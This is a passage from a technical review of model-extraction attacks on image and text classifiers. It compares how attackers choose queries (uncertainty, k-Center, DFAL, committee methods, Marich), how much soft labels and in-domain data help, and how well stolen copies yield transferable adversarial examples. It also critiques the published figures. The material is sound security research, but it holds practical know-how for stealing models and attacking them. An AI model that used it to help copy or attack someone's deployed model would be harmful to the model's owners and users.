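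That argument fails when the labels come from a target model, because small changes can fool the target too. In the linear example, suppose the substitute's boundary is slightly off and the target predicts "yes" only when 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ exceeds 0.5. The target labels (0.2, 0.1) "yes" but would label the altered point "no". Copying the "yes" to the altered point would therefore train the substitute on a wrong label. ActiveThief avoids this by training only on images that the target has labelled. But it also loses the extra training data used in the original DFAL results, so those results are weaker evidence for ActiveThief's version.

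In a two-class linear model, DFAL and the uncertainty rule rank samples identically, since the predicted probability and the distance to the boundary both depend only on *f*(*x*). Their rankings can differ in a deep network, where the output changes faster in some regions than in others. Suppose one image has a score of 5 in a region where the score can change by 50 per unit of distance, and another has a score of 1 where it can change by 5. The linear approximation puts the first image 0.1 from the boundary and the second 0.2. The substitute is more confident about the first image, yet a smaller change would alter its prediction. Ducoffe and Precioso designed DFAL for cases like this because adversarial examples had shown that a network's confidence can be misleading.

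DFAL needs no extra queries, but it takes a lot of computation. DeepFool took 220 milliseconds per image on a small CIFAR-10 network when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran it on a 2015 laptop without a suitable graphics processor. At that speed, ranking 100,000 images one at a time would take about six hours per round. Ducoffe and Precioso reduced the work by ranking only a random part of the pool in each round, and the attacker can also process many images in parallel.

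DeepFool is hard to apply to text because words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixel values can. Pal and colleagues therefore tested only the random, uncertainty and k-Center rules on their text classifiers.

Like the uncertainty rule, DFAL ranks each image separately, so it can fill a batch with near-duplicates. Shukla points out that the chosen images may also lie near only a few of the decision boundaries. A traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes can have boundaries between up to 903 pairs of classes. If the substitute confuses two speed limits in many photographs, those photographs could take up much of a batch while the attacker learns little about the other boundaries.

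### DFAL followed by k-Center

DFAL finds images near a boundary but may choose many similar ones, while k-Center chooses varied images but may include some that are far from any boundary. Pal and colleagues therefore combined them. In each round, the attacker first uses DFAL to shortlist ρ images, then uses k-Center to choose *k* of them to query.

ActiveThief sets ρ, the size of the DFAL shortlist, equal to the total query budget. With a budget of 20,000 queries and ten rounds, the attacker shortlists the 20,000 images closest to the substitute's boundaries in each round, and k-Center selects 1,400 of them. k-Center keeps 7% of the shortlist at any budget if there are ten rounds, but DFAL excludes less of the pool as the budget grows. In a pool of about 100,000 images, it shortlists roughly a tenth for a budget of 10,000 and almost a third for a budget of 30,000. The combined strategy therefore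 behaves more like k-Center alone at larger budgets. Varying ρ independently of the budget would show how much each step contributes.

In the earlier example with three classes, suppose that *a* and *b* lie close to a boundary and *d* does not. A shortlist of two would leave out *d*, which k-Center alone would have picked first. If the attacker has only one query left, they send *a*, since it is farther than *b* from the existing centre.

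Earlier work had already proposed combining uncertainty with diversity. Sener and Savarese describe a 2011 method for classifying satellite and aerial images, by Begüm Demir and colleagues, that filters the pool by uncertainty and then selects for diversity. Ducoffe and Precioso also suggested adding a diversity step to DFAL.

The names of these rules vary between papers. The 2019 version of ActiveThief calls DFAL the "adversarial" strategy, and the VarDetect paper calls the combination "Adversarial + K-Center". Shukla's thesis calls k-Center "Coreset".

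### Errors in the early substitutes

Uncertainty, k-Center and DFAL all depend on a substitute that is least reliable when the attacker makes the first choices. With a budget of 10,000, the first substitute is trained on only 1,000 random images. If the target labelled none of them "horse", the substitute hasn't learned to predict that class and may confidently label horse-like photographs "dog". This gives them low entropy and places them close to the dog images in the k-Center calculation. DFAL may also rank them low, because it measures distance to the substitute's boundaries, which don't yet include a meaningful one for horses.

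Results from ordinary active learning suggest that this problem can be serious for the uncertainty rule. The table shows the test accuracy of a small network that Ducoffe and Precioso trained on handwritten digits, using correct labels and a pool of real digits. "Core-set" is Sener and Savarese's method with the extra optimisation for outliers, and DFAL includes the altered copies.

| Labels | Random | Uncertainty | Core-set | DFAL |
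|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77.56% | 57.96% | 78.86% | 82.77% |
| 500 | 92.83% | 92.52% | 96.52% | 96.23% |
| 1,000 | 95.31% | 96.41% | 98.03% | 98.02% |

Uncertainty selection was almost 20 points worse than random selection with 100 labels, but slightly better with 1,000. The early network may have been too poor to choose good samples, though redundant batches could also have contributed. Core-set and DFAL did not have this problem here. An ActiveThief attacker starts with more than 100 labels, but selects from a pool that is much less like the test data.

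Retraining on each new batch of labels corrects some early mistakes. But the attacker discovers a confident mistake only by querying an image that exposes it, and the uncertainty rule is unlikely to select such an image. A larger set of randomly chosen seed images would help, but would leave fewer queries for the selection rule.

Another remedy is to train several substitutes and query the images on which they disagree, an approach called query by committee. DisGUIDE uses a similar idea to train its image generator. Lewis and Gale discuss theoretical results showing that the error of such a method falls exponentially with the number of queries. These results assume that the labels contain no noise, that a perfect classifier of the chosen type exists, and that the learner can draw classifiers at random from all those that fit the labels so far.

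Lewis and Gale considered all three assumptions doubtful for real tasks. The first two are more plausible in extraction, because a target usually gives the same answer every time and a substitute with the same architecture could in principle match it exactly. The third remains unrealistic for deep networks. The theory also assumes that the unlabelled samples resemble the classifier's test data, but ImageNet photographs do not resemble traffic signs.

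## How much active selection adds

For simple models, an attacker who chooses queries well may need far fewer of them. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) showed that results on query synthesis apply to extraction. Suppose an algorithm can learn any function in a class to within error ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, by asking for *q*(ε, δ) labels. An attacker who runs this algorithm and uses the target model to label its queries gets a copy with the same guarantee for the same number of queries.

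The reduction in labels is clearest for halfspaces, which are two-class models with a flat boundary. Learning a halfspace with *d* features to error ε takes on the order of *d*/ε labels from random samples. An active learner needs on the order of *d* log(1/ε) if the data follow a suitably regular distribution. With 64 features and an error of 0.001, that is 64,000 labels for random sampling and about 440 for active learning, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

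Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied a halfspace classifier for handwritten digits, with 64 features, using 900 hard labels, which cost nine cents at Amazon's prices. The copy's weight vector was within 0.0001 of the target's, with both scaled to length 1. For a breast-cancer model, they needed 400 queries, compared with 970 for the Lowd–Meek attack, which was also less precise.

They also copied support vector machines with curved boundaries, using a version of adaptive retraining that queries only one point per round. This took 5 to 224 times fewer queries than their rerun of adaptive retraining. But on three of the four datasets, the copies were 2.9 to 4.0 percentage points less accurate, so the saving at equal accuracy would be smaller.

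These results don't carry over to ActiveThief. They assume the attacker knows the target's model class and can send any input, whereas an ActiveThief attacker has to pick from a pool of unrelated photographs. For halfspaces, the error is also a distance between weight vectors, which often isn't directly related to the number of mistakes on real data. Even in simple classes, active learning still needs on the order of 1/ε labels for some targets, which removes most of its advantage. Chandrasekaran and colleagues left deep networks to future work, because it is very hard to analyse how many candidate models each answer rules out.

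Querying close to the boundary can even work worse than querying at random. One defence answers each query with a slightly different halfspace, drawn at random. Its labels near the boundary were wrong about half the time, and attacks that sought the boundary failed. Uniformly random inputs still worked because the errors cancel out over many answers, and 10,000 queries were enough for an error of about 0.1.

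### Gains over random choice

Pal and colleagues tested their selection rules with hard labels and five query budgets. For each target and budget, the table shows the best rule and its gain in agreement over random selection, in percentage points. U stands for uncertainty, K for k-Center, D for DFAL and DK for DFAL followed by k-Center.

| Target | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
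| MNIST | 4.2 (K) | 2.5 (DK) | 1.8 (DK) | 0.3 (K) | 0.8 (DK) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 (K) | 2.2 (DK) | 2.1 (DK) | 2.1 (D) | 1.5 (DK) |
| GTSRB | 5.0 (D) | 3.3 (K) | 4.8 (DK) | 3.7 (K) | 2.9 (DK) |
| MR | 0.7 (U) | 3.0 (K) | 2.5 (K) | 2.8 (U) | 1.6 (K) |
| IMDB | 6.0 (K) | 0.2 (K) | 7.1 (U) | 1.4 (U) | 3.7 (K) |
| AG News | 1.4 (K) | 1.7 (U) | 1.5 (K) | 1.0 (K) | 2.8 (U) |

The average gain is 2.5 points, but an attacker couldn't count on that much. The best rule changes from one budget to the next, and picking it requires problem-domain test data that the attacker doesn't have. An attacker who committed to k-Center in advance would have gained 2.0 points on average. The uncertainty rule would have added 1.9 points on text but only 0.4 on images, where it did worse than random choice in 6 of 15 experiments.

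Chance probably explains some of these differences. The published table gives one figure for each combination of rule, target and budget, with no error bars. On IMDB, agreement with random selection fell from 78.79% to 74.70% when the budget rose from 15,000 to 20,000, then rose to 80.71% at 25,000. The table's largest gain over random selection, 7.1 points, comes from that dip. If the random score at 20,000 had been halfway between its neighbours, the gain would have been about 2 points.

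Still, selection does seem to help. Random choice never came first in any of the 15 image experiments or 15 text experiments. If all the strategies were equally good, it would have come first in about three of the image experiments and five of the text experiments.

On MNIST, the best selection rule did better with 15,000 queries than random selection did with 30,000. On traffic signs, 20,000 selected queries did slightly better than 30,000 random ones. On CIFAR-10, selection saved at most about 5,000 queries. These savings are useful but far smaller than the hundredfold difference in the halfspace formulas. Selecting queries in 20 rounds instead of 10 added 0.9 points on MNIST and less than 0.1 on the other two image tasks.

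Active selection clearly improved transferability only on MNIST, where DFAL raised it from 49.77% to 59.55%. On traffic signs, no rule gained more than half a percentage point, and on CIFAR-10 random selection was slightly better than all three rules tested.

### Reruns by other researchers

Schmidl's 2021 master's thesis at Radboud University, *Approximating Black-Box Deep Neural Networks using Active Learning*, tested the same five strategies with smaller budgets. The table shows the best strategy's gain over random selection when the target and substitute were both VGG16 networks.

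| Target | 2,500 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 22.5 | 18.9 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| GTSRB, 10 classes only | 20.7 | 9.3 | 3.0 |

Selection therefore seems to matter most when queries are very scarce, though the copies are poor at that stage. With 2,500 queries, the best copies agreed with their targets on 62% of digits and 29% of CIFAR-10 images.

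Random selection did worse than every other rule across all five target architectures, three datasets and three budgets. This result is much clearer than the original one, but the thesis reports no repeated runs for the substitutes. It also gives identical MNIST scores for the combined rule against two different targets, 62.32% at 2,500 queries and 78.45% at 5,000, which looks like a copying error. With DFAL alone, the MNIST gains at those budgets were 19.8 and 9.9 points. DFAL also raised transferability by 15 to 16 points on all three datasets, a much more consistent benefit than Pal and colleagues found.

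Other reruns are less favourable to selection. Jindal, Goyal and colleagues (*Army of Thieves*, 2023) copied four ResNet-34 classifiers with 30,000 ImageNet queries and hard labels. Uncertainty selection gave 1.6 to 4.9 points less agreement than random selection on all four. Compared with random selection, k-Center was 1.2 points worse on CIFAR-10, no different on CIFAR-100 and Caltech256, and 0.8 points better on the bird dataset.

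*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found that the adaptive strategy from *Knockoff Nets*, which learns which image categories to query, did far worse than random selection. With equal budgets, random selection produced copies with 98.7% accuracy on MNIST, 92.5% on SVHN and 64.0% on CIFAR-10, while the adaptive strategy reached 89.7%, 43.9% and 32.0%. Dziedzic and colleagues trained their substitutes from random weights, whereas *Knockoff Nets* used pretrained ones, which might explain part of the difference. But the results also show that a selection rule can greatly reduce a copy's accuracy outside the setting it was tuned for.

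### Richer answers

The next table compares the gains from selection with those from soft labels in the ActiveThief experiments. The first three numeric columns are for 10,000 queries.

| Target | Random, hard labels | Best rule, hard labels | Same rule, soft labels | Best rule, hard labels, 30,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.64% | 95.80% | 98.61% | 98.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.75% | 64.20% | 77.29% | 78.36% |
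| GTSRB | 67.72% | 72.71% | 86.90% | 86.71% |

Soft labels helped far more than selection on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Selection helped more on MNIST, leaving little room for further improvement. On all three tasks, 10,000 soft labels worked about as well as 30,000 hard ones. Pal and colleagues didn't publish a score for random selection with soft labels, so it is unclear how much selection helps once the attacker has probabilities.

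Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that probabilities produced better copies than labels did in every paper that compared the two kinds of answer.

The halfspace results suggest why. The answer to a yes-or-no query contains at most one bit of information, however well the query is chosen. By a counting argument, determining an arbitrary direction in 64 dimensions to within 0.0001 takes at least about 840 bits. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used 900 queries, so even perfectly chosen queries could have done little better. But 65 almost arbitrary queries are enough to extract a logistic regression that returns probabilities. One query is enough if the service returns the nearest input with the opposite label, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026).

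The same limit on each answer applies to deep networks. A hard label from a ten-class target contains at most 3.3 bits. Most targets already give random photographs a range of labels, so selection can only bring each answer somewhat closer to that limit. Soft labels raise the limit because each one shows roughly where the image lies relative to several boundaries. Pal and colleagues suggest that soft labels help because they let every query train every output of the substitute.

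Decision trees are a partial exception. Chandrasekaran and colleagues extracted four trees from hard labels alone. On two datasets they needed about 13 times as many queries as the path-finding attack, which uses the identity of the leaf each input reaches. On a third they needed only a quarter as many, but their copy can't have been faithful, because its accuracy was 73.1% and the target's was 52.1%.

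### Later selection rules

Army of Thieves is a form of query by committee in which the attacker trains five pretrained networks of different designs on the same labelled images. Jindal and colleagues choose queries by the group's uncertainty, measured in two ways. Consensus entropy is the entropy of the five networks' averaged probabilities, and label disagreement is the entropy of their five votes. If every network gives an image 0.51 for "cat" and 0.49 for "dog", consensus entropy is high but label disagreement is zero, because all five vote for "cat".

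With 30,000 queries chosen by label disagreement, the ensemble's majority vote agreed with the CIFAR-10 target on 83.82% of test images. A single ResNet-34 trained on random queries reached 76.88%. The two results differ in both the queries and the substitute model, and Jindal and colleagues don't report an ensemble trained on random queries.

Their results for individual networks allow a fairer comparison. One of the five was a ResNet-34, like the random baseline, so its training differed mainly in the choice of queries. The table shows this network's best agreement.

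| Target | ResNet-34, random queries | ResNet-34, ensemble's queries | Whole ensemble, best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.88% | 75.33% | 83.82% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.78% | 44.36% | 50.44% |
| Caltech256 | 61.17% | 61.93% | 69.65% |
| CUBS200 (birds) | 36.90% | 39.16% | 50.17% |

The ensemble's choices changed the ResNet-34's agreement by between −1.6 and +2.3 points, so most of the attack's advantage probably came from better substitutes. One member, EfficientNet-B2, reached 87.12% on CIFAR-10 by itself, more than the whole ensemble. But it was a poor basis for further attacks, because only 54.81% of its adversarial examples fooled the target, compared with 97.64% for the ResNet-34, which shared the target's architecture.

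Adding k-Center to consensus entropy made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, but raised agreement by 4.7 points on Caltech256 and 8.5 points on the birds dataset. Varied queries may matter more when the target model has hundreds of classes, since a batch of similar images then leaves more classes without examples.

Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, started from an information-theoretic goal: to maximise the mutual information between the target's predictions and the copy's, which measures how much one reveals about the other. They derived a lower bound on it that the attacker can try to raise:

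$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal L(f(x),\hat f(x))\big]+H\big(\hat f(x)\big)$$

The first term penalises differences between target and copy, and the second rewards queries on which the copy is uncertain. In each round, the attacker narrows down the pool in three steps:

1. Shortlist images with the uncertainty rule.
2. Compute how each image's entropy would change with its pixels, group the images by these gradients and keep those closest to the group centres, for variety.
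3. Find the past queries on which the substitute still differs most from the target, and send the remaining images that lie closest to them.

The third step avoids the problem that the attacker can't know whether the two models differ on an image before querying it, but it doesn't follow from the formula. Taken literally, the first term favours images on which the models already agree, while the algorithm looks for images on which they are likely to disagree. Karmakar and Basu reason that training on disagreements removes them. That is sensible, but it means the formula motivates the rule without proving it optimal.

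Karmakar and Basu report much larger gains for Marich than those reported for ActiveThief, and they averaged their accuracy curves over ten runs. They used 1,863 images of handwritten letters to copy a logistic regression model that classifies digits. The copy reached 73.98% accuracy, compared with 52.60% for the best of five competing rules. With 8,429 ImageNet queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier, Marich's copy reached 56.11%. The paper's text gives the best competitor's accuracy as 42.05%, but its table gives 40.66%.

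The baseline that Marich is compared with on CIFAR-10 looks weak. Pal and colleagues got 63.75% agreement from 10,000 random queries, more than Marich achieved with slightly fewer actively selected queries. The networks and training differed, so this doesn't show that Marich's selection rule is bad. But its 14-point gain over a poorly trained copy may shrink considerably if the attacker trains the copy better.

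Newer attacks often change several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much selection contributes. InverseNet, a 2021 attack by Xueluan Gong and colleagues, uses the target's answers to reconstruct images resembling its training data, then queries the target with those images. AugSteal, a 2024 attack described in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, combines active selection with blended images and a filter based on Grad-CAM, a technique for finding the parts of an image that drive a prediction. *CEGA* (2025) extends query-efficient extraction to models of graph-structured data.

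### Learning from images the attacker never sends

An ActiveThief attacker with a budget of 10,000 queries trains on only about 10% of the pool. Semi-supervised learning also uses the unqueried images, which is how Jagielski and colleagues copied a house-number classifier with only 250 queries.

MixMatch has the substitute model predict classes for several randomly altered versions of an unlabelled image. It averages these predictions, sharpens the average to make it more confident, and uses the result as the image's label. The attacker then trains the substitute on blends of labelled and unlabelled images. This works if the predicted labels are mostly right, which is more likely when the images come from the problem domain.

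Dziedzic and colleagues found that adding active selection to MixMatch had a "negligible effect". They also compared MixMatch with ordinary training on problem-domain images. On CIFAR-10, the MixMatch copy reached 91.7% accuracy with 8,000 queries, while the ordinary copy reached 65.7% with 9,000. On SVHN, the MixMatch copy reached 97.2% with 8,000 queries, and the ordinary copy reached 95.6% with 24,000.

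The MixMatch attacker used a different network and training schedule as well as unlabelled images, so the images do not account for all of the 26-point difference on CIFAR-10. It is also unclear where the images came from. Dziedzic and colleagues write that they took both the queries and an equal number of unlabelled images from the test set, but 8,000 of each would require 16,000 images, and CIFAR-10's test set has only 10,000.

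Active selection adds much less when the pool consists of unrelated photographs. After spending the query budget, Jindal and colleagues searched the rest of ImageNet for images on which all five substitutes agreed with at least 90% confidence and, in most cases, gave the same prediction when the image was flipped. They then trained on up to 100 such images per class. This raised agreement by 0.3 to 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and about 1.9 on CIFAR-100, but lowered it by 1.9 to 2.3 on Caltech256. On birds, agreement rose by 0.5 or fell by 2.9, depending on the selection rule. Jindal and colleagues attribute the losses to class imbalance, because the substitutes were confident about only some classes and the extra images reinforced those at the expense of the rest.

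SwiftThief, a 2024 attack by Jeonghyun Lee and colleagues, uses contrastive learning instead of guessing labels for the unqueried images. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent altered versions of the same image similarly and different images differently. SwiftThief also prioritizes classes that the target has rarely returned, so that the labelled images cover them better.

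## The strategies compared under one protocol

Results from different papers are hard to compare because they use different targets, networks and training settings. Pal and colleagues removed some of these differences when they tested VarDetect, their monitor for extraction attacks. They ran all twelve attacks in the three-class scheme against the same undefended targets, which classified clothing pictures (Fashion-MNIST), traffic signs (GTSR, called GTSRB in other papers) and house numbers (SVHN). Every target and substitute had the same small convolutional architecture, and the NPD attackers picked their queries from ImageNet.

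The table shows each copy's test accuracy and transferability after 100,000 queries, in percent.

| Class | Attack | Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy, GTSR | Accuracy, SVHN | Transferability, Fashion-MNIST | Transferability, GTSR | Transferability, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn | Uniform | 25.33 | 69.10 | 50.71 | 60.74 | 84.51 | 82.51 |
| Syn | Line search | 20.47 | 72.67 | 54.38 | 58.96 | 88.08 | 85.70 |
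| AdvPD | JSMA | 84.66 | 90.44 | 71.12 | 68.73 | 80.81 | 82.30 |
| AdvPD | N FGSM | 83.63 | 83.60 | 67.83 | 72.05 | 85.57 | 83.22 |
| AdvPD | N I-FGSM | 86.19 | 80.72 | 53.15 | 64.19 | 66.00 | 39.75 |
| AdvPD | T-RND FGSM | 82.87 | 85.07 | 68.82 | 71.88 | 84.62 | 82.58 |
| AdvPD | T-RND I-FGSM | 87.34 | 91.11 | 59.75 | 65.67 | 77.90 | 57.27 |
| NPD | Random | 79.64 | 85.69 | 81.93 | 78.74 | 94.56 | 91.30 |
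| NPD | Uncertainty | 83.15 | 83.93 | 82.43 | 80.74 | 94.28 | 92.52 |
| NPD | DFAL | 79.30 | 85.42 | 79.07 | 83.11 | 94.42 | 92.01 |
| NPD | k-Center | 82.25 | 86.60 | 82.76 | 80.35 | 92.97 | 92.11 |
| NPD | DFAL + k-Center | 80.77 | 84.45 | 82.49 | 81.10 | 93.96 | 92.57 |

No class of query gives the most accurate copy on every target. The best AdvPD copy beats the best NPD copy by 4.2 points on clothing and 4.5 on traffic signs. On house numbers, even the weakest NPD copy is about 8 points more accurate than the best AdvPD copy.

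The ranking also depends on the budget. The next table gives the best accuracy in each class.

| Target | Queries | Syn | AdvPD | NPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10,000 | 15.64% | 82.61% | 77.71% |
| | 30,000 | 15.85% | 84.63% | 81.99% |
| | 100,000 | 25.33% | 87.34% | 83.15% |
| GTSR | 10,000 | 17.58% | 73.99% | 59.39% |
| | 30,000 | 44.21% | 85.83% | 74.98% |
| | 100,000 | 72.67% | 91.11% | 86.60% |
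| SVHN | 10,000 | 16.43% | 63.17% | 68.55% |
| | 30,000 | 45.22% | 68.40% | 77.47% |
| | 100,000 | 54.38% | 71.12% | 82.76% |

As the query budget grows, AdvPD's lead over NPD shrinks from 14.6 points to 4.5 on traffic signs, and NPD's lead over AdvPD grows from 5.4 points to 11.6 on house numbers. This could be because AdvPD's altered versions of the same few seeds become repetitive, while NPD's large pool keeps supplying new images. Fashion-MNIST doesn't show the same trend.

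Synthetic queries do surprisingly well on traffic signs when the budget is large. Uniform noise alone reaches 69.10%, while Pal and colleagues got 45.53% agreement from the same number of noise queries in the ActiveThief experiments. Part of the gap might be because those experiments used hard labels, whereas the VarDetect paper describes a service that returns full probabilities. Noise works much worse on Fashion-MNIST, perhaps because clothing pictures, like handwritten digits, have black backgrounds.

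### A discrepancy between the tables

The main text of the VarDetect paper gives a different ranking. Its summary table lists the accuracy of the NPD attack, DFAL + k-Center, as 81.10%, 93.96% and 92.57% on the three undefended targets. The appendix lists those same figures as the attack's transferability and gives its accuracy as 80.77%, 84.45% and 82.49%.

The main text's transferability table has a similar problem. Its NPD scores for undefended targets (78.74%, 94.56% and 91.30%) match the appendix's scores for random selection. The remaining columns in both summary tables agree with the appendix.

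The appendix is probably right about accuracy. Its 84.45% on traffic signs is in line with the other four NPD attacks (83.93% to 86.60%), while the main text's 93.96% would be far above all of them. The error matters most on this target, where NPD beats JSMA, the AdvPD attack chosen for the summary, by 3.5 points in the main text but loses to it by 6.0 points in the appendix.

### What differs besides the queries

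Only the AdvPD attackers start with genuine samples from the problem domain, which they use as seeds. Pal and colleagues did not include an attacker who trains on the unaltered seeds, so readers can't tell from the tables how much the perturbations add. Juuti and colleagues had found that training on unaltered seeds can work well for handwritten digits.

Pal and colleagues also trained the substitute for different lengths of time, with 50 passes over the data in the Syn attacks, 100 in the AdvPD attacks and up to 1,000 in the NPD attacks. The NPD runs stopped after ten passes without improvement, whereas the ActiveThief runs stopped after 100. With 30,000 random ImageNet queries, the traffic-sign copy reached 68.08% accuracy in these runs but 83.84% agreement in the ActiveThief experiments. The measures and networks differ, but stopping too soon could have lowered the NPD copies' accuracy.

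The networks were small by current standards. Based on the layer sizes that Pal and colleagues give, each would have roughly 300,000 to 400,000 parameters, compared with about 21 million in a ResNet-34. The attacker also knew the target's architecture. Results could differ for large pretrained targets, against which unrelated photographs have often worked well as queries.

The Syn class includes no trained generators, so its poor scores apply only to noise and line search. Early generator attacks might not have done much better at 100,000 queries, because DFME wastes many queries on noise at the start, as Thesia and Suthar point out.

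The tables have no error bars, and some scores vary erratically. For example, the transferability of N I-FGSM on house numbers falls from 39.56% to 22.55% between 15,000 and 20,000 queries, then rises to 44.28% at 30,000. A gap of two or three points between attacks is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### Transferability across the classes

The results for transferability are much more consistent. On all three targets, adversarial examples made with any NPD copy, even one trained on random photographs, transfer better than those made with a copy from any of the seven Syn and AdvPD attacks.

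This is surprising because Papernot and colleagues designed the original AdvPD attack to produce transferable examples. Pal and colleagues got a similar result in the ActiveThief experiments, where they compared their attack with their own version of Papernot's, using one-step FGSM and a change of 0.25 per pixel. Random photographs gave 49.77% transferability on MNIST, 85.76% on CIFAR-10 and 93.41% on traffic signs. Papernot's attack gave 40.28%, 82.61% and 84.83%, although it used genuine samples. The CIFAR-10 gap is small, and mostly the same team ran both experiments, so an independent replication would still be useful.

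More accurate copies did not always produce more transferable adversarial examples. On traffic signs, T-RND I-FGSM produced the most accurate copy in the table, at 91.11%, but its transferability was only 77.90%. Uniform noise produced a copy with 69.10% accuracy and 84.51% transferability. This may be because AdvPD queries stay close to a few seeds, while photographs and noise reveal more about the target's behaviour elsewhere. Adversarial examples depend on that behaviour because they lie slightly off the real data. The experiments don't test this explanation, and the longer training of the NPD copies could also have helped.

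Iteration lowered transferability in all six comparisons between one-step and iterated AdvPD attacks. Juuti and colleagues had found that iteration raised it for random target classes on traffic signs, but they counted only examples that made the target model predict a chosen wrong class, whereas Pal and colleagues counted any error.

High transferability doesn't necessarily mean the copy resembles the target. In the same appendix, a Fashion-MNIST copy that VarDetect had reduced to 6.78% accuracy, worse than guessing, still had 46.12% transferability. Large changes to an image in any direction can fool a fragile classifier. A control with random changes of the same size would show how much of each score is due to the copy.

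### How much comes from data the attacker already has

AdvPD's head start is part of a wider problem. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that extraction attacks succeed mostly because the attacker has access to data like the target's own, and that this access matters more than the choice of queries.

The targets were a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.54% accuracy and a language model with 83.64% accuracy on MNLI, a task about how two sentences relate. Both returned full probabilities. The baseline attacker held a random share of the target's training data and queried only that. Other attackers held the same share and added queries from elsewhere until the total equalled the size of the training set. For CIFAR-10, the added queries were noise, images of house numbers or photographs from CIFAR-100. Another test used images generated by DFME, with a budget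 of 20 million queries.

With 10% of the training data and no other queries, the copies reached 79.21% on CIFAR-10 and 77.85% on MNLI. With half of the data, they reached 92.09% and 81.94%. Extra queries improved accuracy by up to 50% for a CIFAR-10 attacker with 1% of the data, but by at most 1.4% for one with half of the data.

The last figure is partly a ceiling effect, since a copy with 92.09% accuracy has little room to improve. Unrelated data helped a great deal when the attacker had few genuine images. An attacker with 500 genuine images who filled the rest of the budget with house numbers reached 75.33%, only 4 points less than the baseline attacker with 5,000 genuine images. The experiment therefore supports the claim best for attackers who already have plenty of problem-domain data, and is weaker as a criticism of attacks like ActiveThief, which use none.

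Shafran and colleagues also built a modified target to test what happens when unrelated queries reveal nothing useful. It works like this:

1. The target makes its usual prediction, with the probabilities softened to make it less confident.
2. If its confidence exceeds a threshold, it returns the real answer.
3. Otherwise, the system finds the group of training images most similar to the query and looks up a wrong class assigned to that group.
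4. It returns a random set of probabilities typical of that wrong class.

The false answers look normal and follow a pattern, so the substitute uses some of its capacity to learn them. Against this target, extra queries helped less, and some attackers did worse than if they had sent only their genuine data. The effect was weaker for MNLI queries made of real words or sentences, which share much of their vocabulary with the target's data.

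This shows that attacks with unrelated data depend on informative answers, which ordinary targets give. The modified target also treats many genuine images as unrelated. At a threshold of 90%, it gave false answers to 15.9% of genuine CIFAR-10 images, and its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 84.1%. At 95%, its accuracy was 60.4%. Some of the damage to the attacks may therefore come from false answers to genuine queries.

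Shafran and colleagues also estimate that a random image has a 0.00001% chance of falling within the CIFAR-10 target's problem domain. They counted an image as in-domain if the target's softened confidence exceeded 90%. Without softening, 59% of random images pass the same test, so the low estimate reflects the softening more than whether random images belong to that domain.

When the attacker queried only genuine training data, copies trained on the target's probabilities, its hard labels or the true labels were about equally accurate, so querying the target gave the attacker little more than labels. But probabilities helped attackers who had little genuine data. With 1% of the training data plus noise, they raised accuracy from 26.43% to 47.24%, compared with a rise from 81.31% to 82.56% with 10% plus noise.

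This helps explain why soft labels gained Pal and colleagues far more with ImageNet photographs than they gained Juuti and colleagues with genuine seeds.

If an attacker uses the target only to label data, the price per query matters. Shafran and colleagues estimate that human labels for all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost about $2,400 on Amazon's platform. DFME's 20 million queries would cost less than that only if each were priced below $0.00012, about a quarter of Google's 2016 price. An attacker with 3,000 genuine images would break even at $0.80 per label. Extraction is more attractive where labelling requires experts, as with medical images.

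This calculation applies to theft rather than reconnaissance, because true labels don't reveal the target's mistakes. Shafran and colleagues measured only accuracy.

### Varying the data while keeping the labels fixed

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues varied the attacker's data more systematically. They trained 180 substitutes against each of three CIFAR-10 targets, always with hard labels and with query budgets from 1,000 to 45,000. The queries were CIFAR-10 images, CINIC-10 images from the same ten classes, or images generated by Stable Diffusion. The table shows how often a pretrained ResNet-18 substitute agreed with a ResNet-34 target trained from scratch.

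| Queries | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.50% | 71.49% | 66.32% |
| 5,000 | 88.54% | 82.24% | 69.52% |
| 10,000 | 91.01% | 84.69% | 73.40% |
| 45,000 | 93.40% | 89.64% | 77.28% |

A thousand CIFAR-10 images worked better than 45,000 generated ones, which supports Shafran and colleagues' main point. CINIC-10 may be less independent of the target's training data than the table suggests, because it combines CIFAR-10's images with others from ImageNet. Unless Oliynyk and colleagues removed the overlap, some of these queries were the target's own training images.

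Oliynyk and colleagues attribute the difference between CINIC-10 and the generated images to complexity, which they judged by comparing the copy's agreement with the target on the attacker's validation images and on real test images. With 45,000 queries, the copy trained on CINIC-10 agreed with the target on 77.88% of validation images and 89.64% of test images, while the copy trained on generated images agreed on 92.94% and 77.28%. The researchers conclude that harder data makes better queries. The experiment can't separate difficulty from realism, because it used only one dataset of each kind and one of them was artificial. But it shows that attackers without real test images can misjudge their copies' agreement with the target by more than 10 percentage points.

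The target's own accuracy also affects the score. When target and substitute shared an architecture and the attacker had 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, agreement came close to the target's accuracy but never exceeded it:

| Target | Accuracy of target | Agreement | Correct predictions copied | Errors copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 91.76% | 90.61% | 94.83% | 43.57% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 93.61% | 93.50% | 98.44% | 21.13% |
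| ResNet-34, pretrained | 97.14% | 96.84% | 98.18% | 51.40% |

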